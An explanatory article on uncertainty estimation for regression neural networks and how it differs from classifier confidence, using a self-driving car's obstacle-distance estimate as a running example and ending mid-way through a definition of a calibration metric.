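# Uncertainty estimation for regression models, and how it differs from classification confidence in safety-critical use

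## What does a regression model predict, and in what ways can it be uncertain?

Regression models predict a continuous quantity from an input, such as the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, a drug dose from a patient's records, or the remaining life of a bearing from its vibration. Classification models choose one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Uncertainty estimation for regression estimates how far the true value may lie from the predicted number. Neural networks, which are now used for much of this prediction, do not provide that estimate unless their designers build it in, and without it users cannot tell whether a given prediction is reliable.

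Suppose a car's perception model receives one image from a forward camera and returns 40 m as the distance to an obstacle in the lane. The car's control software must then decide whether to brake now or wait for the next image. Estimating the distance is a standard regression task. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) describes this kind of model as "regressing range values for each pixel", without any direct measurement of range. It also notes that researchers have paid little attention to adding uncertainty estimates to the strongest models of this type.

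Suppose the car needs 35 m to stop, which is about right for 72 km/h on a dry road with an automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds. If the model predicts that the obstacle is 40 m away and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m, the chance that the obstacle is nearer than 35 m is about 0.6%. For the same prediction with a standard deviation of 8 m, the chance is about 27%.

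### Why the output is a single number

Engineers train a model by choosing a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is, and adjusting the model's internal parameters to make the average loss over many examples with known answers as small as they can. The usual loss for regression is the squared error. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, states that the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, whatever the shape of the noise. The conditional mean is the average of all target values that go with a given input.

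The algebra also shows where the uncertainty goes. Fix an input $x$, write $Y$ for the true distance and $\hat{y}$ for the prediction. Then

$$E[(Y-\hat{y})^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + (E[Y \mid x]-\hat{y})^2.$$

The first term on the right is the spread of the true distances. It doesn't depend on $\hat{y}$, so it doesn't affect training. The second term is zero when $\hat{y}$ equals the mean. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, also derives the mean by setting a derivative to zero, and shows that the absolute error leads to the conditional median instead. With either loss, the network outputs one number per input, so, as *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) states, the mean squared error "does not capture predictive uncertainty".

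Squared error still implies an assumption about uncertainty. Berzal shows that minimising it amounts to fitting the most likely model when errors are assumed to be Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same variance at every input. An engineer can estimate that variance from errors on held-out data, which may be enough for a sensor that always works under the same conditions. It is not enough for the car, because an image taken in fog would be given the same variance as one taken in sunshine.

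The mean can also be a bad summary. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) describes a model that learns steering angles from human drivers at a point where the road splits. From the middle lane, about half of them steer left and half steer right, and the average of the two steers the car at the divider. The same problem can occur with distances. If a blurred shape is equally likely to be something small at 25 m or something large at 55 m, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 40 m, even though the object is not there in either case.

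### Distributions, intervals and what makes them good

A predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for the target at a given input, gives more information than a single predicted value. A classifier normally outputs a distribution already, with one probability per class, though the largest of these, its confidence, is not necessarily reliable. A designer can have a regression model output the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a variance, or a few of its quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. For a Gaussian with a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, the 5% quantile is 36.7 m and the 95% quantile is 43.3 m.

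Those two quantiles bound a 90% prediction interval, a range with a stated 90% probability of containing the true value. With a standard deviation of 8 m, the interval runs from 26.8 m to 53.2 m. Only the lower end matters for the braking decision, which is one reason to want quantiles and not just a "plus or minus" figure.

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which concerns an unknown fixed quantity such as a mean. Suppose an engineer parks the car, takes 100 independent readings of the same target, and knows that single readings have a standard deviation of 2 m. The 90% confidence interval for the mean reading is about ±0.33 m and shrinks towards zero as readings accumulate. The 90% prediction interval for the next single reading remains about ±3.3 m. Using the confidence interval as a prediction interval would therefore give a range ten times too narrow.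 *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the uncertainty is about a model parameter or a future observation. Other texts use the terms more loosely. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, uses "confidence interval" for a range meant to contain the target itself, as do many machine learning papers.

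Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. If 90% intervals contain the true distance in only 70% of cases, they are too narrow, and the model is overconfident. Coverage is normally averaged over all cases, and Haußmann and colleagues warn that a correct average does not imply correct coverage at any particular input. For example, if one scene in ten is foggy, intervals that cover 95% of the clear scenes and only 45% of the foggy ones have an overall coverage of 90%.

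Calibration is a broader property than coverage at a single level. It requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies at every level, so half of the true values should fall below the stated median, 5% below the stated 5% quantile, and so on. A model's 90% intervals can have correct coverage even if its 50% or 99% intervals do not.

Neither property guarantees a useful prediction. A model could ignore the camera and give the same range for every obstacle, the one that holds the middle 90% of all distances in its training data, perhaps 5 m to 75 m. Its coverage would be right as long as conditions stayed the same, but the range would be too wide to use for driving. Useful predictions also need sharpness, which means that the stated distributions or intervals are narrow. The aim is to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

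### Noise and ignorance

A predictive distribution can be wide for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the target that remains no matter how much data of the same kind one collects. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function that links input to target, which more data could reduce.

In the 40 m example, aleatoric uncertainty comes partly from pixel noise. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) lists reflections and occlusions as sources for this task. Another source is noise in the laser measurements used as the correct answers in training. Valdenegro-Toro notes that the error of such range sensors usually grows in proportion to distance, so the noise differs from input to input. Statisticians call this heteroscedastic noise. He compares aleatoric uncertainty to measuring a table with a ruler, where each repeated measurement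 is as noisy as the last.

Epistemic uncertainty arises if the training set has very few foggy scenes, because many different functions then fit the data about equally well, agreeing in sunshine but disagreeing in fog. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how much the right data can help. It added synthetic fog to driving scenes and trained a separate object detection model for each fog density instead of one for all conditions. In very heavy fog, recall (the share of objects present that the detector finds) rose from 0.076 to 0.232, though this result is for simulated fog and for detection rather than distance. The detector still missed more than three quarters of the objects, some of them presumably because of aleatoric uncertainty, since dense fog removes information from the image that training can't restore.

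For a predicted quantity the two parts add up. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D$ for the training data, Haußmann and colleagues write the total variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = E_{\theta}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}(E[y \mid x, \theta]),$$

where the average and the variance over $\theta$ run over the parameter values that remain plausible given the data. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. Imagine three equally plausible models whose predictions for a foggy image are 34 m, 40 m and 46 m, each with a noise of 2 m. The aleatoric variance is 4, the epistemic variance is 24, and the total of 28 gives a standard deviation of 5.3 m. The average prediction is still 40 m, but the chance of an obstacle nearer than 35 m has gone from 0.6% to about 23%.

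Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful because the remedies differ. Collecting more foggy scenes can reduce the epistemic part, while the aleatoric part calls for a better sensor or slower driving. But Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data", since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features. Henning gives the example of a coin flip, whose outcome is aleatoric, and stays fifty-fifty, for anyone who does not measure the throw. Once the throw is measured, the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the physics, and more data can remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the more general point that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric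 uncertainty. In the car example, a single camera cannot resolve whether the blurred shape is 25 m or 55 m away. Adding a radar removes much of that ambiguity, but the network then has a second kind of input to learn about, which is a new source of epistemic uncertainty.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one may collect. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction that can be restated in terms of weather. All training examples come from sunshine, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to some hidden fact. In fog, the label is that hidden fact. The uncertainty about the foggy label stays at exactly one bit however many sunny examples one gathers, but a single foggy example removes it. The standard mathematical measure classes this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, which contradicts the usual definition of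 epistemic uncertainty as reducible, because more data from the training conditions never reduces it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from other conditions removes.

Real sunny scenes are more useful than those in the construction because they carry information about the shapes and sizes of cars. Still, a version of the proof with a small share of foggy examples has a practical implication. If one scene in 10,000 is foggy, collecting far fewer than 10,000 scenes barely reduces the uncertainty about fog. A fleet that mostly drives in good weather can therefore record for a long time and provide little information about the cases that worry its engineers.

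Some authors go further and doubt that two categories are enough. *Position* (2026), which argues for richer ways of representing uncertainty, reports that researchers define the epistemic part in widely varying ways, often treating it as whatever is left over. The two terms remain useful as long as one specifies the model, inputs and data source they refer to.

### When conditions of use differ from training

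Fog is one example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The type of shift matters a good deal for regression.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and target stays the same. KITTI has been the standard dataset for estimating distance from driving images for more than a decade, and it consists mainly of urban and highway scenes in fair weather. The best models have little room left to improve on it, with more than 98% of pixels within 25% of the true depth. In *ROVR-Open-Dataset*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 200,000 frames on three continents, by day and night and in rain, and found that leading models trained on KITTI perform much worse on them. This example is not purely covariate shift, because the cameras also differ, and a change of camera can alter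 the relation between image and distance.

Conditional shift is a change in that relation, so that the same input now goes with a different target. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied it by moving the camera up or down in a driving simulator, as happens when a manufacturer puts a model trained on cars into a truck or a small delivery robot. Raising the camera moves an obstacle down in the image without changing its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object at 40 m moves by 19 pixels when the camera rises by 0.76 m. Networks use vertical position as a cue to distance, as *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) showed for an earlier model, so they misjudge distance when the camera height changes. In the simulator, a detector with almost no average error at the original height (+0.03 m) placed objects 0.63 m too near with the camera 0.76 m higher,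 and 0.53 m too far with the camera 0.70 m lower. Placing objects too far away is the dangerous error for braking. Both errors are systematic, so an interval fitted to the scatter at the original height would be centred in the wrong place.

Extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the range of the training data. The laser measurements in KITTI reach to about 80 m. With the braking assumptions used above, a car at 130 km/h needs about 104 m to stop, so the images that matter most at that speed show obstacles farther away than any whose distance was measured in the training data. The model's predictions for these images depend on how the fitted function continues beyond the data. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this with a network trained on a sine curve between −π and π, whose predictions leave the curve soon after the data end. In his figure, the estimated uncertainty grows as the predictions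 diverge from the curve, as it should in the car. Haußmann and colleagues caution that whether this happens depends on the method, because most methods are calibrated only for data from the same source as the training set.

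## Why does a classifier's confidence score not carry over to regression?

A car that estimates the distance to an obstacle usually also has a classifier that labels the obstacle. The classifier might return "pedestrian" with a confidence of 84%, and its designers don't have to add anything to get that score. The distance model might return 40 m, with no confidence score.

### Where a classifier's confidence comes from

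The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and car become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The confidence is the largest of these.

Softmax guarantees only that a classifier's outputs are positive and sum to one. Training pushes them towards the class frequencies in the data by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that 100 training images look alike to the network, and that 80 show pedestrians and 20 show cyclists. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability $p$ and "cyclist" the rest, its average loss on these images is $-0.8 \log p - 0.2 \log(1-p)$. This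 is smallest at $p = 0.8$, the fraction of images that show pedestrians, even though no image was labelled "80% pedestrian".

That argument describes the best possible network, and real ones can fall well short. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the expected calibration error. They grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct labels, weighting groups by size. The error was 16.5% for a 110-layer network sorting small photographs into 100 classes, mostly because of overconfidence. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one phase of training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images got worse.

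Temperature scaling, the remedy that worked best in their experiments, divides all logits by a single parameter $T$, the temperature, which the engineer fits on held-out data. With $T = 2$, the 84% above becomes 63%. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, the calibration error dropped to 1.3%.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. But temperature scaling worsened another recent network's calibration on images with the two most severe levels of artificial corruption, such as heavy blur or noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure for satellite images under simulated cloud, where a temperature fitted on clear images left the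 calibration error at 0.40.

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to recognise two conditions on chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from a different hospital system. The temperatures fitted on the original data were all below 1, because the networks were underconfident there. Applying these temperatures to the new data raised average confidence in wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and condition, in one case from 72% to 76%. This rise was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The more informative result is that calibration on the new data did not consistently improve.

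Confidence can also be high for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this almost always happens far enough from the data for classifiers built from ReLUs, the common units that keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network consists of many linear pieces. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays within one piece, and from there on the logits grow in proportion to the scale. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) also uses this fact in its proofs. Tripling the logits 3, 1 and 0 to 9, 3 and 0 raises the confidence from 84.4% to 99.7%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes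 that images cannot push the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%, because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem therefore shows only that nothing in the softmax prevents a high score for a foggy scene, not that the scene will get one.

A ReLU regression network is also piecewise linear, so far away from its training data, the predicted distance itself changes linearly, normally rising or falling without limit.

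### What squared error leaves out

A classifier's loss comes from choosing a family of distributions for the target, then adjusting the network to make the observed targets as probable as possible. The same method gives squared error if we assume Gaussian errors with the same variance at every input, and the formula shows why the spread drops out of the loss.

Assume that the true distance $y$ follows a Gaussian whose mean $\mu(x)$ the network predicts from the image $x$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative logarithm of the Gaussian density is

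$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. If $\sigma$ is the same for every image, the second term is constant and the first is the squared error multiplied by a constant. Neither constant affects which $\mu(x)$ is best, so training with squared error produces the same network whether the engineer assumes a $\sigma$ of 2 m or 8 m, and it does not show which value is right.

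A classifier that predicts the probabilities of all $K$ classes specifies the whole distribution. A Gaussian has two parameters, the mean and the variance, and squared error fits only the mean. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) lists squared error for a Gaussian of known variance and the full formula for one of unknown variance.

Squared error ignores the spread of a forecast. Suppose two Gaussian forecasts of the distance to an obstacle both have a mean of 40 m, but one has a standard deviation of 2 m and the other 8 m. If the obstacle turns out to be at 56 m, the squared error is 256 for both, while the negative log-likelihood penalises the narrow forecast much more heavily, at 33.6 against 5.0 for the wide one. If the obstacle is at 43 m, the squared error is 9 for both, while the negative log-likelihood slightly favours the narrow forecast, at 2.7 against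 3.1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that squared error has this property for Gaussians only if their variance is fixed.

A designer can add $\sigma$ as a second output and train with the full formula, although this brings difficulties of its own. The designer must choose to do this, however, and according to *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023), most regression models do not explicitly include the variance in their training objective.

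### When is a number correct?

A classifier's confidence is the probability that its prediction is correct. Suppose a regression model predicts that an obstacle is 40 m away, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The probability that the obstacle is at exactly 40 m is zero, so to get a useful confidence figure, someone has to decide how large an error still counts as correct.

If a prediction's errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m, the prediction has a 38% chance of being within 1 m of the true value, an 87% chance of being within 3 m, and a 98.8% chance of being within 5 m. Its "confidence" therefore depends on the tolerance chosen. A parking assistant and a motorway braking system would need different tolerances, so the same output would have a different confidence in each. In classification, whoever defined the classes has already decided which outcomes count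 as the same.

Benchmarks for distance estimation contain such decisions too. The usual score counts a pixel as correct if the larger of the predicted and true distances is less than 1.25 times the smaller, and two looser versions use 1.25² and 1.25³. *On Monocular Depth Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification Using Classification Approaches for Regression* (Yu, Franchi and Aldea, 2022) reports scores of 95.5%, 99.3% and 99.8% for a standard regression network on the KITTI driving scenes. Even the strictest tolerance is loose for braking. If the model predicts 40 m for an obstacle 33 m away, the ratio is 1.21 and the prediction counts as correct, but a car that needs 35 m to stop would hit the obstacle.

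The standard deviation also doesn't determine how likely large errors are, because that depends on the shape of the distribution, especially its tails. The table compares two distributions with a standard deviation of 2 m: a Gaussian and a Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The last row gives the upper limit on the probability of large errors for any distribution with this standard deviation (Chebyshev's inequality).

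| Error distribution | Error above 3 m | Error above 5 m | Error above 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 13% | 1.2% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Laplace | 12% | 2.9% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Upper limit for any shape | 44% | 16% | 4% |

Gaussian and Laplace distributions give similar probabilities for errors above 3 m, but differ by a factor of more than a thousand for errors above 10 m. Few test sets have enough data from the relevant conditions to show which is closer to the truth. An engineer who converts a standard deviation into a probability of a dangerous error is therefore relying mostly on an assumption about the distribution's tails.

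Regression errors also have no maximum size, and, as the camera-height example showed, their direction matters. Some classification errors are also worse than others, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow rather than the reverse. But a classifier has a short list of possible errors, and the softmax gives a probability for each, so the engineer can weigh them one by one. With only a mean and a standard deviation, the engineer has to assume the shape of the distribution to estimate how likely an error of a given size and direction is.

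One way to avoid the tolerance is to use the expected size of an error instead of its probability. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) require, for example, that the squared errors average 4 m² among all predictions with a stated standard deviation of 2 m. They also propose a counterpart to temperature scaling, which multiplies every stated standard deviation by one constant fitted on held-out data. If the held-out squared errors are on average four times their stated variances, the constant is 2. Like temperature scaling, this leaves the predictions unchanged. It also leaves the ratio between the uncertainty in fog and in sunshine unchanged, so it can't correct that ratio if the model has it wrong. The method also needs a predicted standard deviation to start from, which a network trained with squared error doesn't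 have.

### Entropy and variance

Confidence uses only the largest of a classifier's probabilities. To summarise all of them in one number, researchers mostly use Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the standard choice. For $K$ classes, entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. With three classes the maximum is 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The pedestrian example has an entropy of 0.52, which a reader can place about halfway up the scale without having seen the model before.

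Replacing the sum by an integral gives differential entropy, the version for continuous quantities. For a Gaussian it is

$$h = \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e \sigma^2).$$

The differential entropy of a Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 2 m is 2.11 nats. In kilometres, the standard deviation is 0.002 and the entropy is −4.80 nats. Differential entropy can be negative because a density is a probability per unit of length and can exceed one. The peak density of this forecast is 0.2 per metre, or 200 per kilometre. Even in metres, any Gaussian with a standard deviation below about 24 cm has negative entropy, and as the forecast approaches certainty, its entropy goes to minus infinity instead of zero.

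Changing units shifts all entropies by the same amount, so the differences between forecasts stay the same. For example, increasing the standard deviation from 2 m to 8 m adds 1.39 nats in any unit. But the meaning of an absolute threshold such as "hand control to the driver above 1 nat", which a designer could reasonably use for a classifier, depends on the unit. Entropy also has no upper limit when the target is unbounded. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* that such a target has no natural "uninformative" distribution equivalent to equal probabilities across classes.

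Entropy and variance rank Gaussian forecasts in the same order, but they may rank forecasts with several peaks differently. The blurred shape from above, for example, is equally likely to be at 25 m or at 55 m. If each possibility has a standard deviation of 1 m, the forecast as a whole has a standard deviation of 15 m. Its entropy is 2.11 nats, the same as for the single bell curve at 40 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. Moving the two peaks further apart would not change the entropy, which depends on how concentrated the probability is and not on where it lies. Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, gives the example of a storm forecast. A wind speed of either about 50 or about 200 km/h has lower entropy than a bell curve around 100 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, though only the first forecast leaves open whether the storm will be devastating. He concludes that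 variance may be more informative when the order of the values matters, which it always does for distances.

Variance can also miss epistemic uncertainty. The usual variance-based measure, the second term of the total variance above, is the spread of the predicted means across plausible models. Suppose two equally plausible models both predict 40 m, one with a standard deviation of 2 m and the other of 8 m. As the braking example showed, they give very different probabilities of an obstacle nearer than 35 m. The variance-based measure is still zero because their means are equal, whereas the entropy-based measure that Bülte and colleagues derive for such a pair is 0.38 nats.

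Bülte and colleagues adapted six axioms for measures of uncertainty in regression from earlier work on classification, and proved that both variance-based and entropy-based measures violate some of them. Variance-based measures are never negative, but their epistemic value can be zero when some epistemic uncertainty remains, as in the example. Entropy-based measures avoid that error, but their aleatoric and total values can be negative. They also violate the axiom that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when all plausible parameter values shift by the same amount. Adding 100 m² to both variances in the example raises the standard deviations to 10.2 m and 12.8 m, and lowers the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty from 0.38 to 0.01 nats.

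It is debatable whether that last result is a defect. Two models that output 10.2 m and 12.8 m do seem closer to agreement than two that output 2 m and 8 m. Bülte and colleagues acknowledge that other axioms are possible, but on balance they find variance easier to interpret. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes a measure based on the smallest set of values that holds a given share of the probability. It proves that this measure satisfies a closely related list of axioms, though one of them only in a weak form.

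Alamri and colleagues instead hold that no measure is right in general. They derive entropy-based and variance-based measures from one decomposition of expected loss, in which logarithmic loss gives entropy and squared loss gives variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to construct measures from other losses. On this view, the designer has to decide which errors matter before choosing a measure. For the braking car, the probability that the obstacle is nearer than 35 m is more useful than entropy or variance.

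### Cutting the range into bins

One workaround is to turn regression into classification. The designer divides the range of distances into bins, treats each bin as a class, and trains a classifier with a softmax output. Designers of distance models often make the bins equally wide on a logarithmic scale, so that they are narrower close to the car. With 80 such bins between 1 m and 80 m, a bin at 5 m is about 27 cm wide and one at 40 m about 2.2 m. Most schemes then compute a single distance by averaging the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities.

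A network that outputs a probability for each bin can assign half the probability to bins near 25 m and half to bins near 55 m, which no single Gaussian can express. It can also represent heavy-tailed and lopsided distributions without the designer having to choose a formula for them.

Dividing the output range into bins, however, doesn't give confidence the meaning it has in classification, because the score depends on the bin width, which acts as an error tolerance. If the true forecast is a Gaussian with a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, a 2.2 m bin centred on 40 m holds 42% of the probability. Halving the bin width reduces that to 22%, although the forecast is the same.

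The classifier also treats the bins as unordered categories. With ordinary labels, its loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so it penalises probability placed one bin away as much as probability placed fifty bins away. The usual uncertainty scores ignore the order as well. If a network spreads its probability evenly over three adjacent bins around 40 m, its confidence is 33% and its entropy is 1.10 nats. If it instead gives half to a bin at 25 m and half to a bin at 55 m, its confidence is 50% and its entropy is 0.69 nats. The second forecast is more certain by both scores, even though it leaves unclear whether the car should brake. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) show a similar pair of distributions over ordered classes, with the same entropy of 1.32 but variances of 1.62 and 3.25.

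Some schemes restore the order by changing the labels. They may spread each label over neighbouring bins, or replace the single choice with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the obstacle lies beyond each bin edge. Yu and colleagues compared seven binning schemes with plain regression on KITTI, using two different networks. Most of the papers that introduced these schemes had reported better accuracy than regression, but here plain regression was slightly ahead on both networks. On the first, its root mean square error was 2.798 m, against 2.802 m for the best binned version and 3.14 m for the worst. The difference between regression and the best binned version is negligible, and Yu and colleagues suspect that training settings carried over from the original networks put at least one of the schemes at a disadvantage. The result is still evidence against expecting binning by itself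 to improve accuracy.

They also tested how well different scores identify the pixels with large errors. The test removes the most uncertain pixels step by step and compares how fast the remaining error falls with how fast it would fall if one removed the pixels with the largest actual errors. A perfect ranking scores zero. For one scheme with heavily smoothed labels, a ranking by confidence scored 1.37 and a ranking by entropy 1.39. Yu and colleagues then ranked the pixels by

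$$\sum_{k} p_k\,(d_k - \hat{d})^2,$$

where $d_k$ is the distance that belongs to bin $k$ and $\hat{d}$ is the final prediction. The score improved to 0.16, about as good as the 0.165 of an ensemble of three regression networks. They attribute the poor result for confidence to the smoothing, which flattens the probabilities everywhere. In other words, the step that restored the order of the bins made the confidence nearly useless.

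Their formula is essentially the variance of the binned distribution, so the score that worked best for these classifiers was a regression measure. Across the seven schemes and two networks, each with the number of bins its designers had chosen, it beat confidence and entropy in 13 of 14 comparisons when the error was in metres. It won only 8 of 14 when the error was relative to the true distance. A likely reason is that a variance in square metres tends to be large for distant objects, where absolute errors are large too. The study measured only how well the scores rank errors within KITTI. It did not test whether the probabilities were calibrated or how they behave in unfamiliar scenes. Since a binned model is a softmax classifier, the weaknesses described above are likely to affect it as well.

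Binning also requires a fixed minimum and maximum. Even the scheme in the comparison that chooses new bins for every image keeps them within fixed limits. The probabilities within the range must add up to one, so a model whose bins end at 80 m will place an obstacle at 100 m somewhere nearer, possibly with high confidence. A designer can add a last bin for everything beyond 80 m, but that bin would not distinguish an obstacle at 90 m from one at 300 m. A car at 130 km/h needs about 104 m to stop, so it has to brake for the obstacle at 90 m but can wait for the next image if the obstacle is at 300 m.

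## How can one check whether a stated uncertainty is right?

A single measurement can't show that a stated uncertainty is wrong. Suppose a model predicts that an obstacle is 40 m away, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the true distance is 35 m. The model may have been overconfident, but a correct Gaussian forecast would also miss by at least that much about 1.2% of the time. Engineers therefore check stated uncertainties on many test cases with known answers. They can use several measures, which often give conflicting results for the same model.

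### Comparing stated and observed frequencies

The simplest check is coverage at one level. For $N$ test cases with true values $y_i$ and stated intervals from $l_i$ to $u_i$, it is

$$\frac{\#\{i : l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}}{N},$$

where # stands for the number of cases that meet the condition in braces. With only 100 test cases, chance alone can move the coverage of perfectly correct 90% intervals anywhere between about 84% and 96%.

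Quantile calibration applies the same idea at every level. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) write $F_t$ for the cumulative distribution that the model states for case $t$, so that $F_t^{-1}(p)$ is its $p$ quantile. The model is calibrated if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\{y_t \le F_t^{-1}(p)\} \to p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

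as the number of cases $T$ grows. Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The interval between any two stated quantiles then has the right coverage too.

To test this, one picks several levels $p_j$, counts the share $\hat{p}_j$ of true values that fall below the model's stated $p_j$ quantile, and plots $\hat{p}_j$ against $p_j$. A calibrated model gives a diagonal line. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, a review for chemists, that an overconfident model's curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones. For example, if a model states half the true standard deviation, about 21% of the true values fall below its 5% quantiles and another 21% above its 95% quantiles. The calibration error is the sum of the squared gaps $(p_j - \hat{p}_j)^2$.

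The curve can also be used to correct the stated probabilities. If only 80 of 100 held-out values fall below the stated 95% quantile, one can relabel it as the 80% quantile. Kuleshov and colleagues do this at all levels by fitting a non-decreasing function $R$ to the points of the curve (isotonic regression) and replacing each stated probability $F_t(y)$ with $R(F_t(y))$. This reduced the calibration error of a neural network on all eight small datasets they tried, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it reduced the error on six and increased it slightly on two. For a network that estimates depth from single photographs, the error fell from 0.055 to 0.024.

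When a model predicts several quantities at once, their joint uncertainty needs checking as well as the uncertainty of each one. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, estimated an aircraft's position from camera images of the runway. After they smoothed the estimates over time, the uncertainty was still calibrated for each of the three coordinates but not for the three-dimensional position, apparently because smoothing distorted the stated correlations between coordinates.

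### Calibrated widths that are unrelated to the errors

Quantile calibration averages over all inputs, so a model can be calibrated even if its wide intervals don't fall on the inputs where its errors are large. Levi and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw.

Suppose that half of a model's inputs are easy, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 m, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 3 m. For each input, the model tosses a coin to decide whether to state 1 m or 3 m. Its 90% intervals, which extend 1.64 stated standard deviations to each side, cover only about 80% of the true values. Recalibration widens them to 2.62 stated standard deviations to each side, which raises coverage to 90%. Recalibrating every other level in the same way makes the model perfectly quantile-calibrated, although its stated uncertainty is still chosen at random.

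Levi and colleagues constructed an example in which randomly chosen uncertainties pass the quantile check without recalibration. The true values follow a standard Gaussian, and the model predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on zero, whose width is the absolute value of an independent standard Gaussian random number. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the true values fall below each stated quantile exactly as often as they should. They also generated 50,000 artificial data points with true standard deviations between 0.1 and 1, and drew the stated standard deviations at random between 1 and 10. After recalibration, the calibration curve was almost perfectly diagonal.

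Their own definition, mentioned earlier, avoids this by comparing errors only among predictions with the same stated uncertainty. For a predicted mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, it requires

$$E\left[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid \sigma(x)^2 = s^2\right] = s^2 \quad \text{for every } s.$$

In practice, one sorts the test cases by stated standard deviation and divides them into $B$ bins of equal size. For each bin $j$, one computes the root mean stated variance, $\mathrm{RMV}_j$, and the root mean squared error, $\mathrm{RMSE}_j$. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap:

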